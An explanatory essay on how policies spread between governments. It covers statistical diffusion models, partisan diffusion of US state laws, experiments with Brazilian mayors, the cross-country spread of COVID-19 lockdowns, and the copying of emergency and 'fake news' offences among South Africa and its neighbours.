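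Suppose a country's three neighbours have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and tax rates of 20, 25 and 30 per cent. The country's spatial lag is 10 + 7.5 + 6, or 23.5. If ρ is 0.2 and all three neighbours raise their rates by 5 points, the model predicts that the country will raise its own rate by 1 point the next year.

The researcher has to choose the weights before estimating anything, and that choice reflects a theory of which governments watch each other. The weights need not be based on geography. Simmons and Elkins, in a 2004 study of 182 countries that Gilardi describes, examined how countries opened or restricted payments, capital flows and currency trading. They built separate lags for rivals for capital, countries with the same main religion and several other groups. A country was more likely to change its policy when its rivals for capital, countries of the same religion or fast-growing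 countries had made a similar change. The religious pattern could reflect emulation, or a shared history that led the countries to the same policy separately.

The terms uᵢ and vₜ control for some of this. If Catholic countries have always had tighter currency rules, uᵢ absorbs the difference, and vₜ absorbs shocks that hit every country alike, such as an oil crisis. Neither captures a drought that strikes only the middle of a coast. Gilardi, citing Plümper and Neumayer, cautions that the country terms account for lasting differences in the level of a policy but not for differences in how fast it changes. Using the neighbours' values from the previous year reduces the reflection problem only if governments react with a delay. Studies of the COVID-19 pandemic apply similar models with days in place of years.

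### Designs that come closer to cause

A placebo test looks for an effect where there can't be one. A law that a neighbour passed in year 7 cannot have caused anything a government did in year 5, so if the law predicts the earlier action, the model is picking up similarity between the two governments. *Identification of Causal Diffusion Effects Under Structural Stationarity* (2018) uses this idea to formally test for bias and then correct the estimate. The correction assumes that the same variables continue to affect one another over time. That assumption fails if something that shaped policy in one period has no effect in the next, which is likely in an emergency.

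Researchers can also use comparison cases that are similar but in which influence was impossible. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study by Elwert and Christakis that compared ties through which influence could pass with similar ties through which it could not. Any effect in the second group must come from similarity, and any additional effect in the first group presumably comes from influence. For governments, the comparison might be a similar country with a law that the officials being studied could not have known about, though such a country would be hard to find.

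Researchers also look for direct evidence of influence. Some have surveyed American state officials about which other states they relied on for information, and qualitative researchers read files and interview ministers. Shared wording, such as the typographical errors that spread with California's fair trade law, is similar evidence. Gilardi reports that virtually all qualitative studies find some diffusion, but researchers seldom choose to study laws that didn't spread. Contact between officials also doesn't prove that the second government would otherwise have decided differently.

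Experiments remove the confounders through random assignment. If researchers choose at random which officials receive certain information, the two groups will on average be alike in everything else, including traits nobody has recorded, and the same shocks will affect both. Researchers can't make randomly chosen countries pass a law and then observe their neighbours, but they can randomise what officials hear about laws elsewhere.

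### Sixty years of American state laws

The broadest evidence from ordinary times comes from the United States. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, recorded when states adopted 602 laws between the 1950s and 2020, on subjects from abortion and guns to wills and bicycle helmets. They took most of these from a public database that political scientists had assembled, and added 53 policies that economists had studied, such as the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

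Medicaid is one example of how states' adoption of policies came to follow party lines more closely. When the federal government offered to pay for most of the original programme in 1966, 26 states joined within a year, and a state's voting record did not predict when it joined. From 2014 the federal government offered to pay nearly all the cost of extending Medicaid to more people. States that voted Democratic mostly accepted at once, and many Republican states refused, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited.

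To test whether this was typical, DellaVigna and Kim used a version of the event history model described above that is based on the odds of adopting. For each state that still lacked a law, they counted how many of the 15 nearest states, about a third of the other 47 on the mainland, had it. They scored this count from −1 to 1 by comparing it with what chance would produce. If 16 states have a law, about five of any given state's nearest 15 should have it by chance, so a count of five scores 0.01. A count of ten would be extremely unlikely by chance and scores 0.998.

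They calculated this score in four ways, defining "closest" by geographic distance, by similarity in population and economy, by similarity in the Republican share of the presidential vote, or by whether the same party fully controlled the state government. All four scores use the same scale, so their coefficients can be compared directly.

| Closeness in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
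| Distance | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Republican vote share | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control of the state government | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

A coefficient of 0.64 means that, for a state under one party's control, moving from a chance-level count to the strongest possible clustering among states run by the same party multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.9. For distance in the 2010s, the odds multiplier is about 1.5, so geography still helped predict adoption. It was on the whole the best predictor until the 1990s, and party then overtook it. For states where the parties shared power, adoption by other such states had no predictive value.

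Laws also spread faster. A state's average chance of adopting a given law in a given year rose from 3 per cent in the early decades to 5 per cent in the most recent ones. The increase came from laws that reached between 11 and 20 states within ten years. The share of laws that reached more than 20 states in that time did not change, so the faster spread seems to have stayed within one political camp.

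DellaVigna and Kim say that most of these estimates describe a pattern without proving its cause. States that vote alike may have voters who want similar things, which is homophily again. To check, they added survey measures of voters' opinions and data on migration between states, a rough stand-in for flows of information. The coefficient on vote share for recent decades fell from 0.41 to 0.29, and those for geography and demography fell by more than a third. The coefficient on party control barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.55. Politically similar states also had not become more alike in conditions such as poverty, which counts against the explanation that they had come to share the same problems.

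Researchers also have causal evidence on the effect of party control. Between 1990 and 2020, state governments switched 118 times from divided control to control by a single party. Over the next four years, such a state became about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt a law that fitted the new ruling party's politics, relative to one that fitted its opponents'. Its chance of adopting laws with no party slant, which served as a placebo test, did not change. The same analysis of 141 switches between 1950 and 1989 found no partisan effect.

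This shows that the party in power matters, but it is weaker evidence that states influence one another. Party control is internal to a state, and a new Republican governor might sign a law because Texas has it or because the national party wants it everywhere. DellaVigna and Kim give the example of a common shock in which neighbouring states adopt the same law because they share a lobbyist. They suggest that organisations offering model bills may help explain the growing role of party, but they cannot check this because their data contain no legal texts.

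### What Brazilian mayors did with research

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities to test directly whether evidence about a policy leads politicians to adopt it (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). They chose a cheap policy with a good record, letters that remind people to pay their taxes. In Peru, simple reminders had raised the number of people who paid by 10 per cent, and reminders that also said most people pay on time had raised it by 20 per cent.

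At a convention in late 2016 for mayors about to start a four-year term, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session and did not invite the other 937. An experienced Brazilian instructor described the reminder letters, showed a template and went through the results of the trials, and the mayors took home a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers asked officials in the municipalities whether they were sending reminders.

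Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors came. The researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, rather than attendees with non-attendees, because mayors who give up time to hear about tax research may be better managers anyway. They attributed the whole difference to those who attended and estimated that attending raised the chance that a municipality sent reminders by 10 percentage points, compared with a rate of 32 per cent in the uninvited group. That implies a gap of roughly 4 points between invited and uninvited municipalities. The method requires that the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away, which seems reasonable for an email and a text message.

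The session might have worked only by reminding mayors that unpaid tax was a problem. If so, mayors would probably also have adopted other remedies, but the researchers found no change in the use of financial incentives for paying tax, another common policy. The researchers can't rule out that a recommendation from the same well-known universities would have had as large an effect without the evidence.

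In a separate experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities first estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own area. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about 36 dollars. After seeing a result, most revised their estimate towards it, roughly as in Bayes' rule, but about a quarter did not change theirs at all. The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, though the difference was smaller than the rule seems to require. They gave no more attention to studies from Jamaica and Colombia than to studies from the United States, although the US economy is much less like Brazil's.

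These experiments isolate one part of the learning mechanism. Mayors heard what a policy had achieved, and some adopted it as a result. They did not hear that a rival or an admired neighbour had just passed it, so the 10 points measure the effect of research. Another government's decision could have a larger or smaller effect. The policy was also about as easy to adopt as any policy can be, and a 45-minute talk would probably increase adoption less for a law that costs money or makes enemies.

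Other experiments have varied who the example comes from. Pereira (2022), in *How do Public Officials Learn About Policy?*, notes that governments run by the same party tend to face similar problems and voters, so their similar laws are weak evidence of whether they learn from one another. He used a randomised campaign among local representatives in the United States to isolate the role of party. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, American city officials read descriptions of other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures. Officials who disliked a type of policy on principle were less interested in learning more about it, but emphasising its success, or its adoption by members of their own party elsewhere, could overcome this. This is one way real influence could produce the partisan pattern in state laws.

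### Reviews, and how far the results apply to countries

Mallinson's review article *Growth and gaps*, which he summarises in *What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?* (2021), pooled 507 statistical models from 185 articles on the American states. On average, a state was more likely to adopt a policy when its neighbours had, and less likely when the earlier adopters were ideologically distant from it. Neighbours and like-minded states had a strong influence on laws about moral questions, while domestic politics seemed to matter more for regulation.

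Mallinson also found signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, both for neighbours and for ideological distance. If so, the average effect in published studies is too high. His later work with Jansa is consistent with this. It detected an effect of neighbours on only about a quarter of the policies examined, all of which had spread almost everywhere. Averages across decades may also mislead. In *Who Are Your Neighbors?*, Mallinson followed 556 policies from 1960 to 2014 and found, as DellaVigna and Kim did, that the importance of neighbours and of ideology changed over time.

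Some studies of policy adoption do not measure influence. Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, read 79 articles on policy adoption or diffusion published since 2000 in a leading state politics journal. In 30 of them, the models included no measure of what other governments had done, though many of the 30 used the same event history methods as the rest. Such studies can show which states adopt a policy, but they cannot support a claim that states influenced each other.

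Findings about American states may not apply to countries. States share a constitution, a main language, a national press and two political parties, which makes it easier for policies to spread between them. They also share a federal government, whose grants and rules affect all of them at once. The strong effect of party in recent decades depends on parties that operate in every state, and few national parties in different countries are as closely linked. A neighbour effect measured among states therefore probably overestimates the effect between two countries with different languages and legal systems. Confounding is also a bigger problem between countries, because they differ in more ways that researchers have to measure. Mallinson and Jansa note that nobody has built an international collection of adoption dates comparable to the one for the states.

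The method and, with some caution, the direction of the effects transfer better. Gilardi found near-unanimous agreement, based on studies that control for domestic conditions, that governments' choices also depend on one another across borders. The effects may be modest. In research he cites by Leeson and Dean, a country's level of democracy responded only slightly to its neighbours' level.

The Brazilian results probably apply to some national leaders too. Hjort and colleagues chose mayors partly because they are directly elected and hold considerable personal power, which makes them more like a president who can act by decree than a prime minister who needs a coalition's consent. *Studying policy diffusion at the individual level* reports field experiments that tested whether local officials discount foreign experience and found no such bias. The officials were no less interested in the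 experience of local governments abroad than in that of governments at home, and an endorsement from the European Union did not reduce their interest. They were only choosing what to read about, though, which is far less politically risky than publicly voting for a foreign law.

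## How COVID-19 restrictions spread between countries

In March 2020, governments across the world closed schools, banned public events and restricted movement within a few weeks of each other. *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (Oswald, Suchak and Malleson, 2023) reports that about 8 per cent of countries had stringent measures of this kind at the start of the month and more than 90 per cent did by the end. Policies normally take far longer to spread. The hospital payment reforms that Gilardi and his co-authors studied took 18 years to spread through the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

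According to *Diffusion by Leadership* (2025), a study of five measures around the world, school closures spread fastest. The study counted 157 countries that closed their schools within 56 days of the first country to do so, 140 of them within a month. Workplace closures spread slowest, reaching 104 countries in 80 days. Forty-one countries adopted at least one measure before reporting their first case, on average more than two weeks earlier.

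The speed at which restrictions spread suggests that governments were watching each other, but the pandemic was also a severe common shock. The virus reached nearly every country within months, and governments would have had good reason to act based on the state of their own hospitals alone.

Most of the research relies on the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, whose staff recorded daily what each government had closed or banned, whether each measure was a recommendation or a requirement, and whether it covered the whole country or only part of it. The tracker's stringency index combines these records into a daily score of how strict each country's restrictions were. Because the records are daily, researchers can determine the order in which countries adopted measures far more precisely than they can for ordinary laws.

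### Earlier adopters in the same region

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers five measures in OECD countries from 15 January to 30 March 2020: school closures, workplace closures, cancellations of public events, limits on movement within the country and public information campaigns. Four of the measures reached about 80 per cent of the countries within the same two weeks in March. This surprised the researchers because the countries differed in the age of their populations, their hospital capacity and how far the virus had already spread.

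Sebhatu and colleagues used an event history model covering 36 countries and five measures, with 138 of 180 possible adoptions. A country entered the risk set on the day it reported its first case, and only nationwide measures counted as adoptions. To capture influence between countries, they counted how many others in the same region had already adopted the measure. The regions were Western, Eastern, Southern and Northern Europe, the Americas, and Asia and the Pacific. They also controlled for deaths per 100,000 people, hospital beds, population density, income, inequality and several other domestic conditions.

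Each earlier adopter in the region multiplied a country's hazard, its chance of adopting on a given day, by 1.32 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). Hazard ratios multiply, so three earlier adopters would raise the hazard to about 2.3 times its original level (interval roughly 1.5 to 3.6). For example, a government with a 5 per cent chance of closing its schools on a given day when no one else in its region had done so would have a chance of about 11 per cent once three others had. The effect also appeared in separate models of each measure.

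Only some domestic conditions predicted how soon countries acted. Densely populated countries acted much sooner, and countries with more hospital beds acted later, presumably because they felt less exposed. Countries with more deaths from the virus acted more slowly, if anything, but the estimate was too imprecise to mean much. When Sebhatu and colleagues replaced deaths with confirmed cases, the main results stayed the same.

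Democracy worked in two ways. Each additional point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy lowered the hazard by about 6 per cent, although the upper end of the interval, 0.999, only just excluded no effect. Parliaments, courts and a free press take time, and leaders who need votes may hesitate to shut people in. But stronger democracies also responded more to earlier adopters, which Sebhatu and colleagues had not expected. Their interaction model lets the effect of one earlier adopter depend on a country's democracy score, D:

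hazard ratio for one earlier adopter = 0.471 × 1.013^D

The number 0.471 has no meaning by itself, since it describes a country with a democracy score of zero and no OECD member scores close to that. The average score was 83 with a standard deviation of 9, so 74 and 92 are one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Democracy score | Hazard ratio for one earlier adopter | Hazard ratio for three |
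|---|---|---|
| 74 | 1.22 | 1.8 |
| 83 | 1.38 | 2.6 |
| 92 | 1.55 | 3.7 |

These values are approximate because 1.013 is rounded to three decimals, and the rounding error grows noticeably when the number is raised to the power of 92. A plausible explanation is that leaders of strong democracies waited until their neighbours' decisions made restrictions easier to defend politically. But the OECD's strongest democracies cluster in Northern and Western Europe, so the interaction may partly reflect something else those regions had in common.

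### Political peers, shared languages and the way back down

Mistur, Givens and Matisoff (2020), in *Contagious COVID-19 Policies*, found that cultural closeness mattered as well as geography. Governments followed the social distancing policies of their geographic neighbours, countries with similar politics and countries that shared their language. They analysed daily policy changes during 2020 with a model that controls for each country's lasting characteristics. Sebhatu and colleagues, by contrast, measured closeness by geography alone and saw no clear reason why cultural closeness should matter for pandemic measures.

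The language result is the most useful of these for distinguishing copying from shared circumstances. Countries with a common language can be far apart, as Spain and Mexico are, so a regional outbreak explains their similar restrictions less easily. The result also fits Linos's argument that voters and politicians follow examples from countries that appear in their own news. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many people travel between countries with a common language and can carry the virus with them.

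Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025), in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, followed the OECD countries for much longer, from January 2020 to March 2022. They applied spatial methods, which include the spatial lag model, to daily stringency scores and data on the epidemic. They found that when a country's neighbours tightened their restrictions, it tended to tighten its own in the following days, but there was no detectable effect when neighbours loosened theirs.

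According to *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an article one of the three researchers wrote for the think tank IREF, a country's stringency score rose only modestly when its own deaths per million rose by one standard deviation. It rose roughly twice as much when its neighbours' average score rose by one standard deviation.

A government that copies its neighbours when they tighten restrictions, but not when they loosen them, can become stricter with each wave. Suppose it copies a fifth of any tightening. In each of three waves, its neighbours raise their average restriction score by 20 points and then return it to its starting level. The government's own score rises by 4 points each wave, or 12 in total, and stays there until the government independently decides to lower it.

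The IREF article offers three explanations for the asymmetry. First, emergency committees, experts who had become famous and businesses that benefited from emergency spending all gained from keeping restrictions in place. Second, governments and the public overestimated the danger of lifting restrictions and underestimated the harm of keeping them, most clearly with schools, where many people wrongly assumed that remote lessons were an adequate substitute. Third, leaders who had spent months defending strict rules feared that dropping them would look inconsistent. All three are plausible, but the article doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

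There is some doubt about this asymmetry. According to Oswald and colleagues, an earlier panel study by Mistur and colleagues found that mimicry influenced decisions to abandon social distancing as well as to introduce it. If so, its findings on loosening conflict with those of Curini and colleagues. One possible reason is that the earlier study used data from 2020 alone, whereas Curini and colleagues' data covered two years of waves and reopenings.

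Curini and colleagues also found that countries with weaker institutions copied more. The IREF article explains that governments with capable bureaucracies and reliable data paid more attention to their own epidemic, while less capable ones relied more on their neighbours' example. This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger democracies were more sensitive to earlier adopters, since strong democracy and capable administration tend to go together among OECD members. Both findings could be true, because the democracy study measured the first adoption of five measures, while Curini and colleagues measured every change in strictness over two years. But neither finding reliably shows which governments copy most.

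### A simulation of 164 countries

Oswald and colleagues tested whether imitation could produce the March 2020 lockdown curve almost on its own. They built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many agents follow simple rules. The agents were 164 countries, each either in lockdown or not. They used school closure to represent lockdown because the use of different restrictions rose almost in parallel.

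The model defines the distance between two countries as the average of three gaps, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

distance = (income gap + democracy gap + geographic gap) / 3

Two countries with gaps of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 are therefore 0.06 apart. On each simulated day, the model compares every open country with the 18 most similar countries already in lockdown. If their average distance is below the open country's threshold, it locks down too. Thresholds centre on about 0.13 and are higher for stronger democracies, in line with the finding of Sebhatu and colleagues. As lockdowns spread, each open country's 18 closest matches become more similar to it, which makes it more likely to lock down. A country can also lock down independently, with a chance of around 1 per cent a day. That chance is higher where the population is dense and democracy is weak, but the model takes no account of infections.

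The average of 100 runs matched the real curve with a correlation above 0.99 and a largest error of about 10 percentage points, in the middle of the month. The model was much worse at predicting which countries would be in lockdown. In mid-March it was right about only a little over half of them, about as good as chance. Oswald and colleagues then compared the runs with real data every few days, dropping those that fitted worst and duplicating those that fitted best. This cut the total error in the overall curve by about 30 per cent but barely improved the predictions for individual countries.

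The close match doesn't prove that countries imitated each other, because Oswald and colleagues built imitation into the model's rules and then adjusted the model until its curve resembled the real one. For instance, they chose a peer group of 18 because it gave the most plausible curves. They did not run a model in which each country reacted to its own growing alarm, and such a model might have fitted just as well. The ten countries on the imaginary coast also produced an S-shaped curve without any contact between them.

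The weak predictions for individual countries are more informative. A good account of who copies whom should predict which country locks down next, and this one hardly did so in the two weeks that mattered most. The simulation shows that much could have depended on chance if imitation was strong. In some runs, the mass lockdown did not happen because too few countries locked down on their own initiative early in the month.

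### Mimicry or a shared threat

Neighbouring countries share epidemics, but the main model of Sebhatu and colleagues accounts for deaths inside each country and not for those next door. In early March 2020, an Austrian minister might have wanted to close schools out of alarm at Italy's crowded hospitals, whatever the Italian government did. A model that counts earlier adopters in the region can't separate this response to Italy's epidemic from a response to its policy.

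Deaths are also a poor measure of how threatened a government felt, because they lag infections by weeks. If daily infections double every three days and death follows infection by three weeks, daily infections double seven times before a patient dies, a 128-fold increase. Ministers who understood this would not have waited for deaths to rise, so the weak effect of deaths is not evidence that they ignored the epidemic. Confirmed cases are more up to date, but they depend on how many people a country tests.

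Another problem is that the model measures time from each country's first case, so it doesn't by itself account for events that affected all countries on the same day. In mid-March, alarm grew daily almost everywhere, and so did the number of earlier adopters. In the model, the hazard rises by a factor of 1.32 with each earlier adopter, so it is about 4 times as high with five as with none. If growing alarm had quadrupled every government's daily chance of acting during the same two weeks, the model could have produced a similar ratio without any copying.

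Two announcements reached every government during those weeks. On 11 March the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic and called on all countries to act. On 16 March Imperial College London released a simulation study that recommended distancing for the whole population, home isolation of cases, and school and university closures.

Sebhatu and colleagues reply that exposure to the same threat is "at best, a partial answer". Their main results did not change when they added a term for the period after the WHO's declaration. This supports their reply, but a single step on one date cannot represent alarm that built up over weeks. They also found that the number of earlier adopters in a country's region had a stronger effect than the number across the whole OECD. A regional outbreak would produce this pattern but a warning that reached every country at once would not, so the comparison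 is better evidence against a worldwide signal than against a shared epidemic.

The Imperial study can explain only part of the wave of restrictions. Within five days of the WHO's declaration, 31 countries had closed their schools and 46 had cancelled public events, and the study came out only on the fifth day. It also suggested that banning public events would have relatively little effect on deaths, yet such bans were among the most widely adopted measures.

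The WHO's influence is easier to test because it recommended only some of the measures that governments adopted. It favoured closing schools and workplaces and cancelling events, but advised against restricting international and domestic travel. *Diffusion by Leadership* reports event history models for all five measures. The WHO's declaration on 11 March sped up adoption of the three it recommended and had no effect on the two it discouraged. If governments had only been reacting to the alarm that spread around that date, they should have adopted travel restrictions faster too. The comparison isn't perfect, since governments may have wanted travel restrictions at a different stage of the epidemic from school closures, whatever the WHO advised.

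The researchers call this mechanism leadership. Governments adopted measures actively promoted by the WHO, which they trusted and which had no power to punish them. Some of the similarity between countries therefore came from following the same advice rather than from copying neighbours. The researchers also found that countries imitated one another on all five measures, including the two that the WHO opposed.

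According to *The value conflict between freedom and security*, national pandemic plans written before COVID-19 included school closures but not border closures, so the rapid spread of school closures is hard to interpret as diffusion. The IREF article gives the plans less weight, because they left out many of the measures or recommended them only in specific circumstances. Border closures are probably a better test of copying, since governments had not planned for them and the WHO advised against them.

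Even so, governments probably influenced one another. A government that acted before its first case was not reacting to infections it had found at home, although it may have been reacting to news of infections abroad. The link between countries with a common language is hard to explain by a regional outbreak. The asymmetry that Curini and colleagues found is also evidence against a shared threat as the only explanation. Epidemic waves fall in neighbouring countries as well as rise, so if shared waves explained everything, neighbours' restrictions should have loosened together too, unless governments reacted to rising infections at once but to falling infections each at its own pace. The ratio of 1.32 probably overstates copying, but none of these studies shows by how much.

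### Where neighbours mattered less

Some governments with the same neighbours responded differently to the virus. *Follow my leader*, a plain-language account of a study by Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, contrasts Finland and Sweden. Finland closed its schools and put its capital under quarantine, while Sweden was reluctant to restrict movement or to close all schools and workplaces. Ferraresi, Kotsogiannis and colleagues compared 132 countries and found that governments on similar epidemic paths chose very different lockdown strategies. The researchers connect these differences to domestic politics and institutions.

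These findings concern how strict countries were, but in March 2020 countries were strikingly similar in when they acted. Two governments can close schools in the same week and then differ for a year over when to reopen them or whether to close workplaces too. A study of timing will therefore tend to find more diffusion than a study of strictness in the same countries.

American states differ from one another less than countries do, so comparing them involves fewer confounders. How early a state ordered a lockdown was not associated with how early its neighbours had done so, but was strongly influenced by political factors. DellaVigna and Kim likewise found that states' COVID policies spread along party lines, as most of their recent laws had. The lack of a neighbour effect suggests that a shared epidemic doesn't always make neighbours act at similar times, even when the virus crosses borders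 easily. This makes it a little more credible that the regional pattern among OECD countries reflects influence between them.

### Copying and copying badly

Copying another government's restrictions isn't necessarily a mistake. Sebhatu and colleagues give two reasons for a government to follow others when the facts are uncertain: the others may know something it doesn't, and if it acts late, it may be accused of letting people die. They quote the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who thought the second could lead to irrational priorities. The first reason is sound within limits, which can be found with a short calculation.

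Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its outbreak is bad enough to justify closing schools. Its neighbours face the same outbreak, and each neighbour's scientific advisers judge such questions correctly 70 per cent of the time. If one neighbour closes its schools on its advisers' recommendation, the government should raise its estimate to 70 per cent. If a second neighbour does the same on independent advice, the estimate should rise to 84 per cent, and a third neighbour acting on independent advice should raise it to 93 per cent.

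But if the second and third neighbours had merely copied the first, their decisions would add no new information, and the estimate should have stayed at 70 per cent. A government that treats the three decisions as independent will be far too confident. If the first neighbour was wrong, which happens 30 per cent of the time, every government that follows it is wrong too. Each government can therefore act sensibly on what it sees while the group as a whole learns very little.

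In early March 2020, governments had good reason to follow other countries even on weak evidence. When infections double every three days, a week's delay means about five times as many infections, whereas a government that closes schools a week too early can reopen them. Sebhatu and colleagues say their study cannot determine the best time for any country to act. They suggest only that some countries may have imposed restrictions sooner than necessary, which raised costs and tired their populations before the measures were most needed.

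A year later, governments had plenty of their own data and so less reason to follow other countries. Governments that still responded to their neighbours' tightening but ignored their loosening would tend to keep restrictions for too long. Curini and colleagues conclude that some policies might have been repealed too late. The IREF article concludes that governments probably erred towards restrictions that were too strict and lasted too long, seriously harming children's learning and mental health. Evidence of copying cannot establish this without an estimate of how many infections the restrictions prevented at each stage, which is still disputed.

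The article also argues that governments emulated others without learning from them, since policies spread from the closest countries rather than from those that had contained the virus best. This is good evidence against learning from the most successful countries, but a nearby country with an average record may be a better guide than a distant one with an excellent record if the nearby country has the same variant, season and cross-border commuters.

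The article's example shows how hard it is to call a particular decision a mistake. In the winter of 2020–21, Switzerland reopened its ski resorts, accepting a possible surge in infections because it trusted its capacity to cope. Neighbouring Italy kept its resorts closed because it feared it could not manage if reopening went wrong. Italy did not copy Switzerland's loosening, which fits the asymmetry, but it had a reason based on its own institutions.

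## How emergency laws were copied during the pandemic

Governments needed legal power to order people to stay at home. In early 2020, some already had it in their public health laws. Others declared a state of emergency, which lets the executive temporarily set aside some ordinary rules and rights, or wrote new laws within days. Researchers have recorded the dates of these laws far more thoroughly than they have compared the wording, so it is often hard to show that one government copied another, even when it is easy to show that they acted at the same time.

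### States of emergency

Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, recorded whether 180 states declared an emergency over the virus between 1 January and 12 June 2020. They used two public databases, including ICNL's *COVID-19 Civic Freedom Tracker*, and their own searches of news reports. An emergency was declared in 101 states (56 per cent). According to *As many state of emergency declarations during the first wave*, a University of Gothenburg summary of the study, that was as many emergencies in half a year as in the previous decade. Italy declared first, on 31 January, and nearly all the others followed between early March and early April. Declarations were common in Latin America, while South Asia had few or none.

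Lundgren and colleagues then estimated each state's chance of having an emergency in force on each day. They measured influence by counting the states in the same region that had already declared one. They adjusted for factors including deaths from the virus, the strictness of existing restrictions, past emergencies and income, and included a time trend to account for alarm that grew at the same pace everywhere. States were significantly more likely to declare an emergency when many others in their region had done so. The result held when they drew the regions differently and when they controlled for the emergency powers in each constitution.

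The level of democracy mattered even more. Weak democracies were more likely to declare an emergency than either strong democracies or dictatorships. Dictators can often impose restrictions without a declaration, while leaders of strong democracies risk a backlash from voters. Trinidad and Tobago, a strong democracy, resisted its region's example. Its location and below-average preparedness made a declaration very likely in the model, but its prime minister argued that an emergency would only give the police more power and citizens fewer rights.

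Better-prepared countries declared emergencies less often, but the difference was not statistically significant in the 2020 version of the study. The university's summary still lists preparedness among the three main patterns, but the finding is tentative.

Domestic deaths had no significant effect on emergency declarations, and 50 states declared an emergency before anyone there had died of the virus. Latin American countries acted early in their epidemics, while East Asian countries acted after theirs had begun to level off. A shared regional epidemic is therefore a less convincing explanation for neighbours' similar decisions than it was for school closures. But neighbours can also share a political history. India relied on executive decrees, and its past experience of emergency rule had made declarations extremely unpopular. If other South Asian governments had similar reasons to avoid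 declarations, they would appear to have influenced one another even though they had not.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, instead explain emergency declarations by the power governments gained from them. They scored constitutions by what an emergency allows the government to do, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media. Governments with more to gain were more likely to declare. Leaders who could already rule by decree had less need to. Among democracies with weak decree powers, 79 per cent declared an emergency, compared with 41 to 60 per cent of those with strong ones. Bjørnskov and Voigt did not include neighbours' declarations in their model, so they cannot tell whether those also mattered. They also conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, although in their estimates governments were more likely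 to declare as reported infections rose.

Governments could copy another country's decision to declare an emergency, but most had little foreign text to copy. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and a government that declares an emergency usually invokes its own. *Public Health Emergencies and Constitutionalism Before COVID-19* notes that there is no standard blueprint for declaring a health emergency, and that differences between constitutions can prevent a rule from being transplanted directly from one legal system to another. Nobody appears to have compared the wording of the declarations across countries.

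Governments showed little sign of coordinating their emergency measures. The WHO declared an international health emergency on 30 January, but nearly all national declarations came in March or early April. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states that suspend rights in an emergency to notify the United Nations, but only a small minority of states did so.

### Offences of spreading false information

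Laws against false information are better evidence of copying, because governments had to write them. Lim and Bradshaw (2023), in *Chilling Legislation*, searched 178 countries and territories for laws that mention terms such as "fake news" or "misinformation" and found 105 passed or amended between 2011 and 2022. The yearly total was 19 in 2018, 10 in 2019, 36 in 2020 and 8 in 2021. It was highest in 2020, but the wave of laws had started before the pandemic.

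Not all 36 laws were about the virus. Ethiopia's, for example, deals with hate speech and disinformation in general. Lim and Bradshaw count 17 national governments that banned the sharing of certain information about COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Two counts from 2020 are similar. *Fighting the ‘Infodemic’* (Radu, 2020) reported in July that 18 governments had acted through decrees or emergency legislation. Wiseman's *Rush to pass ‘fake news’ laws during Covid-19* reports that by autumn the tracker of the International Press Institute, a press freedom group, had recorded at least 17 countries.

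These totals are probably too low. Radu counts only two jurisdictions in Africa, but South Africa, Botswana and Namibia all had such offences in force by mid-April 2020, and Eswatini also created one that year.

Those four countries provide the clearest evidence of shared wording. South Africa published its regulation on 18 March. The text, reproduced in Power Law Africa's *COVID-19* (2020), makes it an offence to publish anything "with the intention to deceive any other person" about the virus, anyone's infection status or the government's measures against it. It applies to all media, "including social media". Eswatini's regulation repeats both phrases and covers the same three subjects, as MISA's *Analysis of COVID-19 Regulations vis-à-vis Freedom of Expression in the SADC Region* shows. Botswana's regulations, published on 2 April, use similar words. Namibia Fact Check's *Decoding the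 criminalising of COVID-19 disinformation* describes Namibia's offence, dated 17 April, as "mostly a replication" of South Africa's.

Four sets of drafters are very unlikely to have separately chosen the same phrase and such a specific list of subjects. South Africa's text is older than Botswana's and Namibia's and is the obvious model, though a shared adviser or a regional draft could also explain the resemblance. None of the governments seems to have published an account of how its lawyers drafted the text.

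The three neighbours also made the offence harsher:

- **Botswana** set a maximum of five years in prison, or a fine of 100,000 pula (about $8,100), or both. South Africa's maximum prison term was six months.
- **Eswatini** added the spreading of any rumour or unauthenticated information about the virus.
- **Namibia** added "any false or misleading statement", whether or not the person who published it meant to deceive anyone.

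Namibia changed only a few words of the South African text, but this removed its main protection, so people could be prosecuted for sharing a false story they believed. Namibia Fact Check points out that the country's constitution does not allow the government to suspend freedom of expression, even in an emergency. The change made the borrowed law fit Namibia's institutions less well, although adaptation is meant to improve the fit.

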